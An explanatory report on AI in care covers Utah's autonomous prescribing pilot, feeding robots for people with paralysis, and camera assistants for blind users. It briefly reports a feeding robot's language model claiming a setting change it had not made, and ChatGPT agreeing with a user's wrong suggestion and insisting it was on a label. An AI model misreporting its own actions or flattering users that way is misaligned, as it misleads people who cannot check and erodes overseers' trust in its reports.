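By the rule of three, if there were no errors among the first 100 patients, the error rate would probably be below 3%. If there were none among the first 500, that limit would fall to 0.6%, which is low enough to relax checks for a cream that might make someone's face peel, but far too high for a drug that could kill.

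Nolla's actual target allows more errors than that. It requires 95% agreement, so the app and the physicians can differ on five of the first 100 patients, and five disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. A system that disagreed with physicians 7% of the time would still pass about three times in ten. Some disagreements will be harmless, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

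The ban on missed hard stops deals with the dangerous cases, but there may be very few of them to miss. If five of the first 100 patients should not get the drug and the app catches all five, the calculation has to use 5 instead of 100:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

The app could have a perfect record and still miss nearly half of unsuitable patients in the long run. If the record were still perfect after 500 patients, 25 of them unsuitable, the miss rate could be as high as 11%. Nolla could get a much better estimate before launch by testing the app on several hundred invented patients who should all be refused, such as a woman who mentions only in passing that she is pregnant.

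All these limits rise if reviewers miss errors. If a physician catches only half the errors after seeing the app's recommendation, finding none in 100 patients puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 6%. A second reviewer who works independently would catch half of what the first one missed, lowering the limit to 4%. But if both reviewers look at the same flattering photographs and incomplete questionnaire, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second reviewer will add little.

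Reviewers may also have legal reasons to agree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. A physician who expects juries to think this way will hesitate to overrule a prescribing app.

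Two inexpensive measures would help. The physicians could choose a treatment before they see the app's choice, so that any agreement is independent evidence for that choice. The state could also add some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage, where none would reach a patient, and count how many the reviewers caught. If they caught 45 of 50, a clean record would deserve much more trust than if they caught 20.

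Rare reactions are a different problem because they can occur even when the prescription is correct, so a reviewer cannot see them in advance. If one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous allergic reaction to a cream, the chance of seeing it among 500 patients is about 5%. The weekly check-ins can detect a reaction if patients answer, so the company should find out what happened to those who stop answering. The pilot could also rely on what doctors already know about these drugs, most of which patients have used for years.

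The patients will also change. The first 500 are adults who signed up early for a new service. Fadul hopes one day to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Teenagers may answer a question about pregnancy less honestly if a parent is holding the phone, and birth control pills can cause blood clots, so the acne results would be almost no use for judging either. A gradual change in patients during the pilot is harder to spot. Redness is less visible on dark skin, and if only 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as 6% even if the pilot finds no errors among them. The company should report agreement separately by skin tone and restart the count when it changes the model.

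### After the 500th patient

A 10% sample will quickly reveal a common fault. If the app starts choosing the wrong strength for one patient in five, the first monthly check will almost certainly show it. But each rare error has only a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so on average nine faulty prescriptions will go out before a physician sees one, even if the physician catches every error in the sample.

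Reviewing only a random sample is therefore a poor use of scarce physicians' time. Nolla also passes uncertain cases to physicians, which helps if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. The company could also have them review every patient who reports a bad reaction, everyone who asks for a different treatment, and all patients from groups that were rare among the first 500. A smaller random sample would still be necessary to find mistakes nobody had thought to look for.

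Utah's own officials doubt that this kind of check counts as supervision. In November 2026 the state's AI office published a draft law that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Nonalgorithmic lists what would not count, including checks on a sample, checks after the patient has the result, and reviews by a clinician who has too little time or information. By that definition, Nolla's prescriptions get a meaningful review only in the first stage.

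The draft would allow the later stages only under a sandbox agreement, which could not waive liability for malpractice. Anyone who controls a system that acts before clinician review, including its developer, could be sued like a doctor, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This would give the companies a strong reason to keep looking for errors after the state stops requiring them to. Legislators have not yet voted on the draft.

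Utah is also setting up a network of outside evaluators to assess products independently, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The same announcement included August AI, which is to renew prescriptions for about 148 medicines, starting with the less risky ones, and Expect Fitness, whose software drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. If the evaluators publish their methods and results, they could supply what Hippocratic AI's tests lack.

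### The FDA stands back

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats disease, while the states license doctors. A chatbot that prescribes seems to need permission from both. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which would make Utah its regulator. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had approached the FDA. Some experts think the company's activities now fall under the FDA's authority.

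The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July. According to The Insider's Russian summary of the same story, the agency also said that it had authorised no AI chatbot and intended to show restraint. Utah's agreements waive only state rules, so the agency could still act against any of these companies.

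Whether a mental health chatbot is regulated as a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims. A product sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, while one sold for "wellness" or companionship can often avoid FDA review, even if depressed people use both in the same way. A developer that runs a trial like Therabot's and asks for permission to treat patients therefore takes on costs that a less careful competitor can avoid by changing its advertising. The FDA's outside advisers on digital health met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, but such meetings do not set rules.

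Money may force a decision on autonomous clinical AI before safety concerns do. Senator Bill Cassidy has drafted a bill under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical task on its own. Medicare patients are on average much older and sicker than adults with mild acne and take far more medicines that can interact.

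## Robots that feed people who cannot feed themselves

A feeding robot has to bring a fork to someone's face dozens of times in a meal, so it cannot protect that person by keeping its distance, as a delivery robot can. The person often cannot lean back, push the arm away or wipe up a spill.

Many disabled people still want a feeding robot. Tyler Schrenk, who had quadriplegia after a spinal cord injury, for a long time let only his mother feed him, and sometimes preferred not to eat. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge". He helped the University of Washington design one, but died in 2023, months before a planned trial in his home. His friend Jonathan Ko, a Seattle patent attorney who also has quadriplegia and who appeared on OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2025), took his place. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by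 Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, reports how the robot did on campus and in Ko's home.

### One bite in six steps

The Washington robot is an arm that holds a fork, with a camera at its wrist and a sensor that measures the force on the fork. Users control it from a web page on their own phone, tablet or laptop. Somebody else has to set it up and cut the food into bites.

| Step | What the robot does | Main hazards |
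|---|---|---|
| Choose a bite | Shows the plate on the user's screen; the user taps a piece | The piece is too big, too hot or unsafe for this person to swallow |
| Pick it up | Pushes the fork into the food | The fork misses, or holds the food too loosely |
| Carry it | Swings the arm to a point in front of the face | The arm hits someone, or hot food falls |
| Wait until the user is ready | Finds the face, then waits for a tap or continues automatically | The fork sets off while the user is chewing or coughing |
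| Transfer | Moves the fork in a straight line to the mouth | The fork hits a tooth, a lip or an eye, or the user chokes |
| Withdraw | Moves back after a tap, or when the camera shows an empty fork | The fork leaves too early, or stays at the mouth |

Choking is the most dangerous of these hazards. A high spinal cord injury weakens the muscles people use to cough, so food that most people would cough up can block the airway. The robot cannot clear the airway, and someone who is choking cannot call for help. Heat is easier to overlook, because an ordinary camera cannot measure the temperature of food.

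Soup also makes spills more likely. *Study in Spoons*, a March 2026 workshop paper by Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues, describes tests of the Washington arm with a spoon. Keeping the spoon level to prevent spills left the software fewer routes to the mouth, and the arm sometimes rose above the eater's head or reached around the side of the wheelchair. A man with quadriplegia who had used the fork version watched videos of these movements and said he "would have kill-switched immediately".

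### Six meals on campus

The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports that the team had tested the robot mostly in its laboratory until 2024. That year, Ko and five other people with motor impairments, aged 42 to 62, each ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria.

| User | Bites picked up / attempts | Other problems the user solved | Times researchers stepped in | Typical time per bite |
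|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 / 19 | 8 | 1 | 2 min 26 s |
| P2 | 24 / 37 | 2 | 10 | 1 min 10 s |
| P3 | 31 / 45 | 7 | 7 | 1 min |
| P4 | 30 / 34 | 22 | 3 | 1 min 10 s |
| P5 | 23 / 29 | 5 | 1 | 1 min 15 s |
| Ko | 14 / 18 | 3 | 2 | 1 min 41 s |
| All | 137 / 182 | 47 | 24 | |

The fork picked up food on 75% of attempts, but success varied widely by food. For P3, it picked up a piece of brownie on all 7 attempts but a strawberry on only 4 of 17. Carrying the food to the mouth was much more reliable. The robot stopped where the user could eat the bite 94% of the time for P1 and every time for the others.

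Users dealt with failed movements by pressing "retry", sending the arm back or choosing another piece of food. Of P4's 22 problems, 15 were unwanted windows on his phone, such as a request to sign in to Google, and he closed them himself. Researchers moved plates, straightened the fork in the gripper and restarted crashed software. A restart button in the app would let users restart the software themselves, but someone who cannot use their hands needs another person to move a plate or straighten the fork.

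Some hazards did not count as failures. P5 forgot she had to send the fork away and left it at her mouth for about a minute while she talked. P1 chatted for around two minutes with the arm in front of his face. Neither was harmed, but a fork there would be in the way of anyone who suddenly needed to cough or lean forward.

The meals were also slow. People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. Four of the five participants other than Ko ranked speed as the improvement they wanted most.

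### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. The robot managed at least 80% of the transfers by itself in six of the meals, and at least 80% of the pick-ups in five.

The main problem was light from windows, lamps and white surfaces, which interfered with face detection. At one point the detector mistook reflections on Ko's forehead for a face, so a carer put a cap on him. When detection was poor, he did not want the fork "nearing my eyes", so he switched to steering the arm himself. This took many button presses until he found a resting position from which he could bring the fork straight to his mouth by turning a single joint, using only one button.

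The researchers had not foreseen this solution, which let Ko finish meals that the automatic system could not complete. But it also meant the robot no longer checked where his face was. The arm went to where his mouth had been when he set it up, and would have gone there even if he had slipped down in bed, although the limits on force still applied. A developer who lets users work around a failed sensor should therefore also test the robot without that sensor.

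An occupational therapist judged that the robot had moved Ko from "dependent" at meals to needing "supervision", with a carer on standby. One carer did the laundry while Ko ate. He enjoyed using the robot at dinner but could not work while eating, because he types by dictation, which he cannot do while chewing. "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated", he said.

Five days is too short to show how worn parts, a progressing illness or growing trust would change the risks. Rainbolt and colleagues mention a successful two-week deployment, but they cite this five-day study, and the team does not appear to have published a longer trial since. People have used simpler machines for far longer. Researchers at Cornell University interviewed one person who had eaten with Winsford feeders for over 20 years, until the second one broke.

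### A robot that takes requests

The Cornell interviews, with 21 people who need help to eat, shaped a different robot. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm that also offers drinks, holds a cloth to the mouth and can place food inside the mouth of someone who cannot lean forward. People wanted different things from it. One wanted it to move as fast as possible until it neared the head, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly.

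Users change the robot's behaviour by telling it what they want. GPT-4o turns a request into new settings, such as low, medium or high speed, and ordinary software rejects any value outside a fixed range. The model can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from positions the team has tested. Because it cannot invent movements, it can do far less harm than a planner that decides a care robot's whole task.

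The robot can still misunderstand requests. Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, asked to end each sip with a button, and the robot applied the button to food and mouth-wiping too. She needed several more requests to correct this. An occupational therapist told the robot not to wait for a signal before bringing a bite. It reported that it had made the change but kept waiting. That mistake was harmless, but a robot that reports it will wait and then doesn't could push a fork at someone who is coughing. The on-screen confirmation should show the stored settings directly, not a language model's summary of them.

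Whitneck and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury, each ate three meals at home with the robot. Over the six meals, it picked up food in 87% of attempts and delivered it in 92%. Researchers stepped in 18 times, often because the web page had stopped responding. Both users felt more in control and more independent than with their professional carers. They are co-authors who had worked on the project since 2022, so a newcomer might find the robot harder to use.

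The most worrying failure, the arm falling, hardly shows in those percentages. It happened during one of Howe's three meals and during an additional meal with him, which the team abandoned and did not count. Jenamani and colleagues suspect a drop in voltage. They report that the robot remained safe, and they tested it thoroughly before continuing. An arm that drops when it loses power can land on the person below, so brakes that lock when the power fails would be worth their extra weight.

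### Protection close to the mouth

A feeding robot needs force limits that change from step to step, whereas factory robots can rely on a rule against touching people. The Washington arm stops if the force on it exceeds 1 newton, about the weight of 100 grams, as it approaches the face. The limit is 50 newtons when it picks up food and 4 newtons for everything else. The force that pushes a fork through broccoli can also push it through a lip, so the limits fail to protect the person if the software confuses one step with another.

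Speed matters because every stop takes time. The Washington robot moves to and from the mouth at no more than 12 centimetres per second. A separate program, called a watchdog, checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the stop button are connected. If the arm receives no "all clear" for half a second, it stops. In that time the fork can travel

0.12 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.06 m

or 6 centimetres, so if the sensor fails when the fork is closer than that, the fork may reach the face before the arm stops. The watchdog had plenty to do in the campus trial, because the force sensor kept losing its Wi-Fi connection. A cable would be more reliable, but the designers had avoided one because it could restrict the arm and trip people.

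FEAST has safeguards that do not rely on detecting a fault in time. When the arm puts food inside the user's mouth, it yields like a soft spring if the user pushes against it. The fork holder has a weak point designed to snap under too much force, which leaves only the fork tip in the mouth, disconnected from the arm, even if the software has crashed.

A robot that can locate a person's face still has to detect when that person is ready to eat. An open mouth is a better signal than the face's position when someone eats alone, but in company people also open their mouths to talk. *WAFFLE* (2025) tested three ways of timing bites with 15 people. The table shows how many found each method's timing appropriate.

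| How the robot decides | Eating alone | Eating in company |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 8 | 13 |
| Open mouth | 15 | 11 |
| Wearable sensors that detect chewing | 15 | 13 |

The sensors did best overall, and two people with motor impairments also approved of their timing. But the ratings measure comfort, and a robot with good ratings can still, once in a thousand bites, offer food to someone who has not swallowed. The user may choke if the robot offers a bite too early, whereas the food only gets cold if it waits too long, so designers should accept many unnecessary delays to avoid one early bite.

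For meals with other people, Howe taught FEAST to wait until he had held his mouth open for five seconds. The robot reported that its new detector was 83.33% accurate. Users record between six and ten examples of a gesture, so the detector must have got five out of six right, on the same examples the software had used to build it. Giving the result to two decimal places makes such a small test look much better than it is.

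Tests on young volunteers can also make these protections look more effective than they are. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes another Cornell system that stops when the force gets too high, and reports tests on five people per task, aged 20 to 26. Those tests are weak evidence that the system would be safe for a frail person with a poor cough.

### A stop control that needs no hands

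An emergency stop is normally a button pressed by hand, which someone with paralysed arms cannot use. The obvious substitutes tend to fail when this user needs them. Voice control does not work with a full mouth, and a choking person cannot speak. Ko operates his phone with a mouth joystick and clicks by sucking on a straw, which Nanavati and colleagues describe as a possible choking hazard while he is chewing. When the fork was at his face, he also had to move his head around it to reach the joystick.

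Both teams therefore gave users a separate physical button within their reach. Someone who can turn their head could press a switch beside their cheek without using their hands or mouth. Another solution is to have the fork approach only while the user keeps pressing the switch. A user who starts to cough and lets go would then stop the robot without having to find a button. Pressing throughout a meal would be exhausting, but the robot could require it for only the last few centimetres of each approach.

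Stopping immediately can also be unsafe. The arm can freeze above the plate, but if it freezes with the fork in the mouth of someone who cannot move their neck, that person cannot pull away. The arm should instead back out slowly the way it came, and go slack if it meets resistance.

The campus meals showed why a stop control needs its own tests. During Ko's meal, the arm made an extremely large, unexpected swing. He pressed the emergency stop, and it worked at once. When the arm did the same during P3's meal, a researcher pressed the button and nothing happened, so a colleague shut down the software instead. The team later replaced a worn adapter and made the robot reject plans with such large swings. The watchdog was supposed to check that the button was connected, but a connected button can still fail to register a press. The user can check that a press registers in a few seconds by pressing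 the button before every meal from their eating position.

P5 pressed the stop button by accident, and researchers had to restart the software before she could go on. If every press stops the meal until help arrives, people will hesitate to use the button when they are only slightly worried. The Washington app also has a pause that users can undo themselves, which is a better choice in most moments of doubt.

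### Two failures a meal

Suppose a meal takes 40 bites and the robot succeeds with 95% of them. The expected number of failures is

40 × 0.05 = 2

and the chance of a meal with none is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At three meals a day, that makes 42 failures a week.

The effect of those 42 failures depends on who can fix them. If the user has to call a carer every time, the carer must stay nearby, and the user, though no longer fed by a person, must repeatedly ask for help. If the user can fix nine failures in ten alone, only about four a week need a carer, and about 82% of meals pass without a call. If the user could fix none, the robot would have to succeed with 99.5% of bites to get the same result. Recovery controls that let users fix this many failures therefore reduce calls for help as much as a tenfold cut in the failure rate, and are probably much easier to build.

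Today's robots fall well short of this example. On campus, researchers stepped in 24 times over 137 bites, or about seven times per 40-bite meal. They had to help at least once in all six campus meals and all six Cornell meals. A trained carer could have done much of what they did, such as moving a plate or refreshing a web page, but nobody has yet published a count of meals with only a carer in the room.

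The average also gives a missed strawberry the same weight as a fork stuck at the mouth. A supplier should report separately how often the user recovered alone, how often someone had to come and help, and how often the user was in danger until help arrived. Even one failure of the last kind per thousand meals would be about one a year for each user, so a carer would always have to be within earshot.

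### Who decides which risks are worth taking

The campus participants rated carers and the robot on the same questions. All six felt more independent with the robot and valued that, even though four were less confident that they would remain safe with it than with a carer. Five of the six still agreed that they had felt safe with the robot.

Disability advocates call the right to make such choices the dignity of risk. Other adults take risks such as riding motorcycles and eating steak alone, and losing the use of one's arms does not make a person less able to judge danger. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England, an unwise decision is likewise not in itself a sign that someone cannot decide. Being fed by a person also has drawbacks. Carers can hurry people, and Schrenk sometimes went without food because he so disliked being fed.

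Carers and institutions have reasons to be more cautious. A care home would gain little from a resident's independence, but if the resident choked, its staff would have to deal with the emergency and the home would have to answer to the family and the regulator. Some residents also cannot understand the risk well enough to accept it, and a home may find it simpler to have one rule for everybody.

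Neither side has a figure for the risk. The campus trial and the six Cornell meals delivered about 200 bites. Even if none had caused harm, by the rule of three the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.4% of bites, or more than one a day for someone who takes 120. Showing that a robot makes its user choke less than once a year would take about 131,000 bites without choking, which is three years of one person's meals. Users can agree to an uncertain risk, but developers should tell them it is uncertain.

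Adults who understand the danger should decide about risks that fall on them alone, such as a faster arm, a metal fork or a carer in the next room. A home can fairly insist on protections that do not burden the user, including a breakaway fork, a watchdog and a stop button tested that day. The hard cases are limits that keep one person safe but make the robot useless to another. FEAST kept food at least 7 centimetres from Whitneck's mouth, which was too far for her, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6. Without a researcher in the house, the user and an occupational therapist could make such changes together and keep a record of them.

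A lack of time may rule out using the robot before anyone discusses risk. Ko's carers said they sometimes had to feed him because he was in a hurry and there was no time to set up the robot. He expected them to offer to feed him if setup took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

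## Camera assistants for blind and low-vision people

A blind person who uses a phone app to identify a tin's contents from a photo cannot check the answer by reading the label. In a survey reported in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), one respondent said an app had confused canned pears with canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic.

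### From photograph to answer

Be My AI, Microsoft's Seeing AI and similar apps now rely on vision-language models. The user takes a picture, and the app sends it to the model with a written instruction, for example to describe in one sentence what a blind person would find useful. The model divides the image into small patches, turns each patch into numbers and generates words that fit the image and the instruction. If the user asks a follow-up question, the app sends the picture again with the conversation so far. Smart glasses work the same way but leave the wearer's hands free, and live video lets people ask questions while they move the camera.

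Because the model generates likely words, it can fill a gap in the picture with a guess. GPT-4.1, for example, recognised a pack of Tide Pods detergent when the photograph cut off part of the name. But such guesses can also mislead. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) includes a user's account of Be My AI describing a familiar bar and listing brands of drink that the bar did not sell.

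People mostly use these assistants for everyday tasks such as reading post, choosing a shirt or checking whether a room is tidy. Of the 86 blind and low-vision Americans in Garg and colleagues' survey, 69% would usually rely on AI alone to read a food label, and 45% would do so for a medicine label, although several apps warn against this.

### Counting the errors nobody notices

Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, and d the share of wrong answers that the user detects. The share of all answers that are wrong without the user noticing is

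e(1 − d)

Suppose someone reads 100 labels with an app that gets 5% of them wrong, and notices 40% of the errors. The number that slip through is

100 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.4) = 3

Suppose an older app got 10% wrong, but its mistakes were so crude that the user noticed 70% of them. That also leaves three unnoticed errors per 100. A developer can therefore halve the error rate without making the user safer if the remaining errors sound more plausible.

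Nobody has a reliable general value for d. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind people trying out an object recogniser caught only about half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, perhaps because many of the objects had similar shapes and sizes. People can also stop checking. Some of the Tanzanian pupils accepted a robot's wrong sums although they could do the sums themselves. The formula also gives a wrong soap scent the same weight as a wrong medicine dose, so it is best to apply it separately to each kind of task.

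### Touch, sound and a second opinion

Before these models arrived, users had good reason to distrust scene descriptions. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 people spent two weeks using an app built on an older Microsoft captioning system. The researchers analysed 316 entries and judged that only 32% of the descriptions matched what a sighted person would say. Users rated the descriptions an average of 2.43 out of 4 for trust and 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction. They took about one photograph in eight to test the app on something they already knew.

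Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in 2023 about how they check camera assistants' answers. One rejected the answer "possibly ice pop" because the packet felt like corn on the cob. Another can often tell tinned beans from tomatoes by shaking the can. A school employee asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, called the number and reached the school counsellor. People also compared apps, but this didn't always show which answer was right. When one app reported a clock and another a hat, the user knew only that something was wrong. For important questions, people asked a sighted person they trusted.

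These methods work best when the user already knows something about the answer. In interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), one user caught a wrong measurement only because they knew the subject. Touch and sound may not reveal a mistake, since a bottle of 100-milligram tablets can feel and sound exactly like a bottle of 200-milligram ones.

Challenging the assistant's answer is not a reliable check either. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was really a white cane, and it did not change its answer. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem. ChatGPT correctly identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the user suggested the scent was peppermint citrus, it agreed and then insisted that this was the scent on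 the label. Asking the assistant to read out the label word for word is safer than asking a question that suggests an answer.

### Better descriptions and more trust

Two of the researchers from the 2024 diary study repeated it with a vision-language model, GPT-4o. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues collected 551 entries from 20 people between October and December 2024. The first description of each photograph was now free of errors 92% of the time. Average satisfaction rose to 4.13 out of 5, and trust was 3.76 out of 5.

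The app did much worse when people asked follow-up questions, which they did in 68% of entries. It gave wrong information in response to 22.2% of these questions and declined to answer another 10.8%. For questions about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained an error. Typical mistakes were wrong addresses, cooking times or doses, which the user would have struggled to notice.

Only 6% of the rated entries received one of the two lowest trust scores. This figure is not directly comparable with the error rate, because the ratings cover whole entries and the error rate covers single answers. But the gap suggests that many errors went unnoticed, especially as users who gave low satisfaction scores often knew enough to recognise the mistake. One user found out while boarding a plane that the seat number was wrong. High ratings from people who cannot check the answers are therefore weak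 evidence of accuracy.

All 20 participants were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Beginners might notice fewer errors. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) also points out that as people trust these assistants more, they start using them for more serious tasks, such as reading medical records. An unnoticed error can then do more harm, even if the error rate falls.

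### Photographs taken without looking

Developers often test vision models on pictures that sighted people took, with the object sharp, upright and in the middle. Someone who can't see the screen may cut off half of a tin's label, hold the tin upside down or not notice that the light is off. Holding the tin in one hand and the phone in the other also makes blur more likely. In the 2024 diary study, 64% of the photographs had poor lighting and nearly half did not show the whole object, although only 8% were blurred.

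Garg and colleagues measured the effect on 1,859 photographs that blind people took of household products. They counted a model's description as correct only if it included the product, brand and variety.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
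| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 25.1% of all the flawed pictures, compared with 1.5% of the clear ones. If users noticed half of these errors, an error would go unnoticed in about 13 of every 100 flawed pictures and fewer than 1 of every 100 clear ones. Some of the errors are only missing details, such as answering "beans" without saying which kind, and users are more likely to notice these.

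GPT-4.1 would score almost perfectly on a benchmark of clear pictures. Even this test leaves out some hard photographs, because the researchers kept only those that most of the sighted people who saw them could describe. They also could not test expiry dates or full ingredient lists. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably do better, but a developer can find out only by testing them on photographs like the ones used here.

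### Live video and glasses

A live camera should make bad pictures less of a problem, because the assistant can tell the user how to improve the view. This sometimes worked in Chang and colleagues' test with eight blind and low-vision people. ChatGPT told one man to tilt a chocolate bar away from the light to reduce the glare, and it then read the label. It also correctly identified which of three bars had the most cocoa.

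But ChatGPT answered only when someone asked. It told one user it would speak up when the main label on a spice bottle came into view, then stayed silent the whole time the user slowly turned the bottle. Another user had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times. When ChatGPT could not read an ingredients list, it listed what such seasonings usually contain and asked the blind user to check the label.

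Glasses are also limited because the camera points wherever the head does. *Vid2Coach* (2025) tested Meta's glasses and found problems with motion blur, a narrow field of view and objects outside the frame. The researchers warn that late or wrong advice could have serious consequences for someone cooking over a flame. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) lists a trial in which 13 blind or low-vision people each tried six set scenarios and succeeded in 63 of 78 attempts. A failure rate of about one in five is tolerable if users know when an attempt has failed, so future trials should count unnoticed failures separately.

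### Four ways to catch a mistake

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to express uncertainty. Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether this would help. Some thought a low confidence score would save them time, because they would know to find a person. Others did not want more to listen to, and one objected that the software would be judging its own accuracy. That is a good objection, because a fluent model can be confident and wrong. When ChatGPT's user asked whether it was sure about the peppermint, it said yes. Garg and colleagues report that even the best prompt for telling a model when to abstain reached only 78% accuracy on similarly poor photographs.

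Many errors come from poor pictures, so asking the user for another one can help. The table above suggests a large benefit, although it compares pictures of different products, not better and worse pictures of the same one. But users already take many pictures. In the survey, 63% usually needed two or three, and two-thirds of those who said what the hardest part was named getting a good picture. Only six of the 86 felt very confident about why a photograph had failed. As one put it, "you have to tell someone how to fix it". An instruction such as "move the phone a hand's width to the left" would help more than a warning that the image is unclear. People with a tremor or weak hands may not be able to follow even that, so models also need to get better at reading poor pictures.

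A second model has the best experimental support. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked three models to describe each picture three times. Software then summarised where the nine descriptions agreed and differed. The 15 blind and low-vision participants were 4.9 times as good at identifying unreliable claims with this summary as with a single description. With a single description, they probably caught at most a fifth of the unreliable claims, because 4.9 times that share cannot exceed 100%. In the formula, the summary greatly increased d without changing e.

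Comparing models' answers doesn't reveal a mistake that all the models make. Models given the same blurred image tend to make the same errors. In Garg and colleagues' test, all four models failed on one blurred, sideways photograph of a cough medicine. An app should therefore take a new picture before asking a second model, so that a fault in the first picture doesn't affect both answers.

The last remedy is to ask a sighted person. Be My Eyes connects users to volunteers by video, and Aira connects them to trained staff for about $65 a month. Just over half of the survey's respondents would mostly turn to people when safety matters most. A person can ask what the user is trying to do and notice that the important label is on the other side. But volunteers are not always available, and users may not want a stranger to see a pregnancy test or a bank statement. People also make mistakes. Garg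 and colleagues could not use an existing set of human descriptions as their answer key, partly because the paid workers who wrote them sometimes misidentified the product.

A second picture is enough to identify most tins, but for medicines the user should also have a person read the label, or use a method that doesn't need a camera. Some blind people use ScripTalk, which identifies a prescription from a radio tag on the packaging, so blur and framing don't matter.

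### Obstacles and street crossings

A wrong answer about a kerb may leave less time to reconsider than a wrong answer about a tin. All eight people in Chang and colleagues' test complained that ChatGPT's directions were inaccurate or unclear. It described a staircase behind one woman when the camera was pointing forwards and there was no staircase. It directed another participant to a lift "behind the door" because buildings often have that layout. It also did not keep track of where people had been, and gave cheerful encouragement while they were going the wrong way.

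The participants coped by combining ChatGPT's answers with their own skills. In corridors they used a cane to find obstacles and asked ChatGPT mainly about signs and lifts. A woman with some sight found an entrance by following ChatGPT's instruction to head for the bright area and listening for people coming in. Using both is sensible because the cane gives reliable information about the next step and the camera can find things far beyond the cane's reach.

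ChatGPT warns users not to rely on live video for navigation or for decisions about health or safety. However, the warning appeared on the screen only briefly, and screen readers, which read a display aloud, did not pick it up, so the people who most needed the warning could not read it. A spoken warning that the user has to acknowledge would fix this.

Directions can be dangerous even when each statement in them is true. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) contains a sample answer that directs the user to a shop and mentions bollards and cars, but not that the shop is across a street. To train a model to give safer directions, the paper pairs this answer with an improved version that adds the crossing and the signal. But the improved version also says the user can cross if they hear no engines from the right, when a quiet electric car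 or a car from the left could still be coming.

Delay makes crossings even harder. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres every second, so if an answer takes two seconds, the car is 28 metres closer than the image showed. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) mentions research that used GPT-4V to assess the risk of crossing for blind pedestrians. But there appears to be no published figure for how often current assistants wrongly report that a road is clear.

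The rate of false all-clears would have to be very low. Someone who crosses four roads a day makes about 1,460 crossings a year, so one false all-clear in 10,000 crossings would mean one about every seven years. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 crossings without a false all-clear. Developers could run most of these tests on recorded video, without putting anyone near traffic. Until they have, an assistant can reasonably help a pedestrian find the crossing and its button, but should leave the decision to cross to the pedestrian.

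### Robot guides, dogs and canes

A robot guide physically leads the user and is usually a four-legged machine with a handle or leash. It avoids the need to breed, train and look after a dog. It can also use a map and recognise a lift button, which most dogs cannot do.

The most direct comparison between a robot and a guide dog involved only one user. In *Navigation beyond Wayfinding* (2026), the robot found a lift in 24 seconds, while the dog took 56 because the user had to keep repeating the command. The dog was faster over a whole route, but the user had to intervene twice when something distracted it. The dog also moved more smoothly around its owner, whom it had known for years. The results suggest that robots are better at finding specific things and dogs are better at travelling a whole route, but one person and one dog cannot show which is safer in general.

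Many other studies of robot guides reveal little about how well the robot works without human help. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) used a hidden human operator in place of the robot's intelligence, which is a good way to learn what people want but cannot reveal the software's mistakes. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) describes a comparison on real streets in which someone also controlled the robot remotely. That study found that travellers work out the route together with a dog or robot rather than simply handing navigation over to it, so a test has to measure how the traveller and guide perform together.

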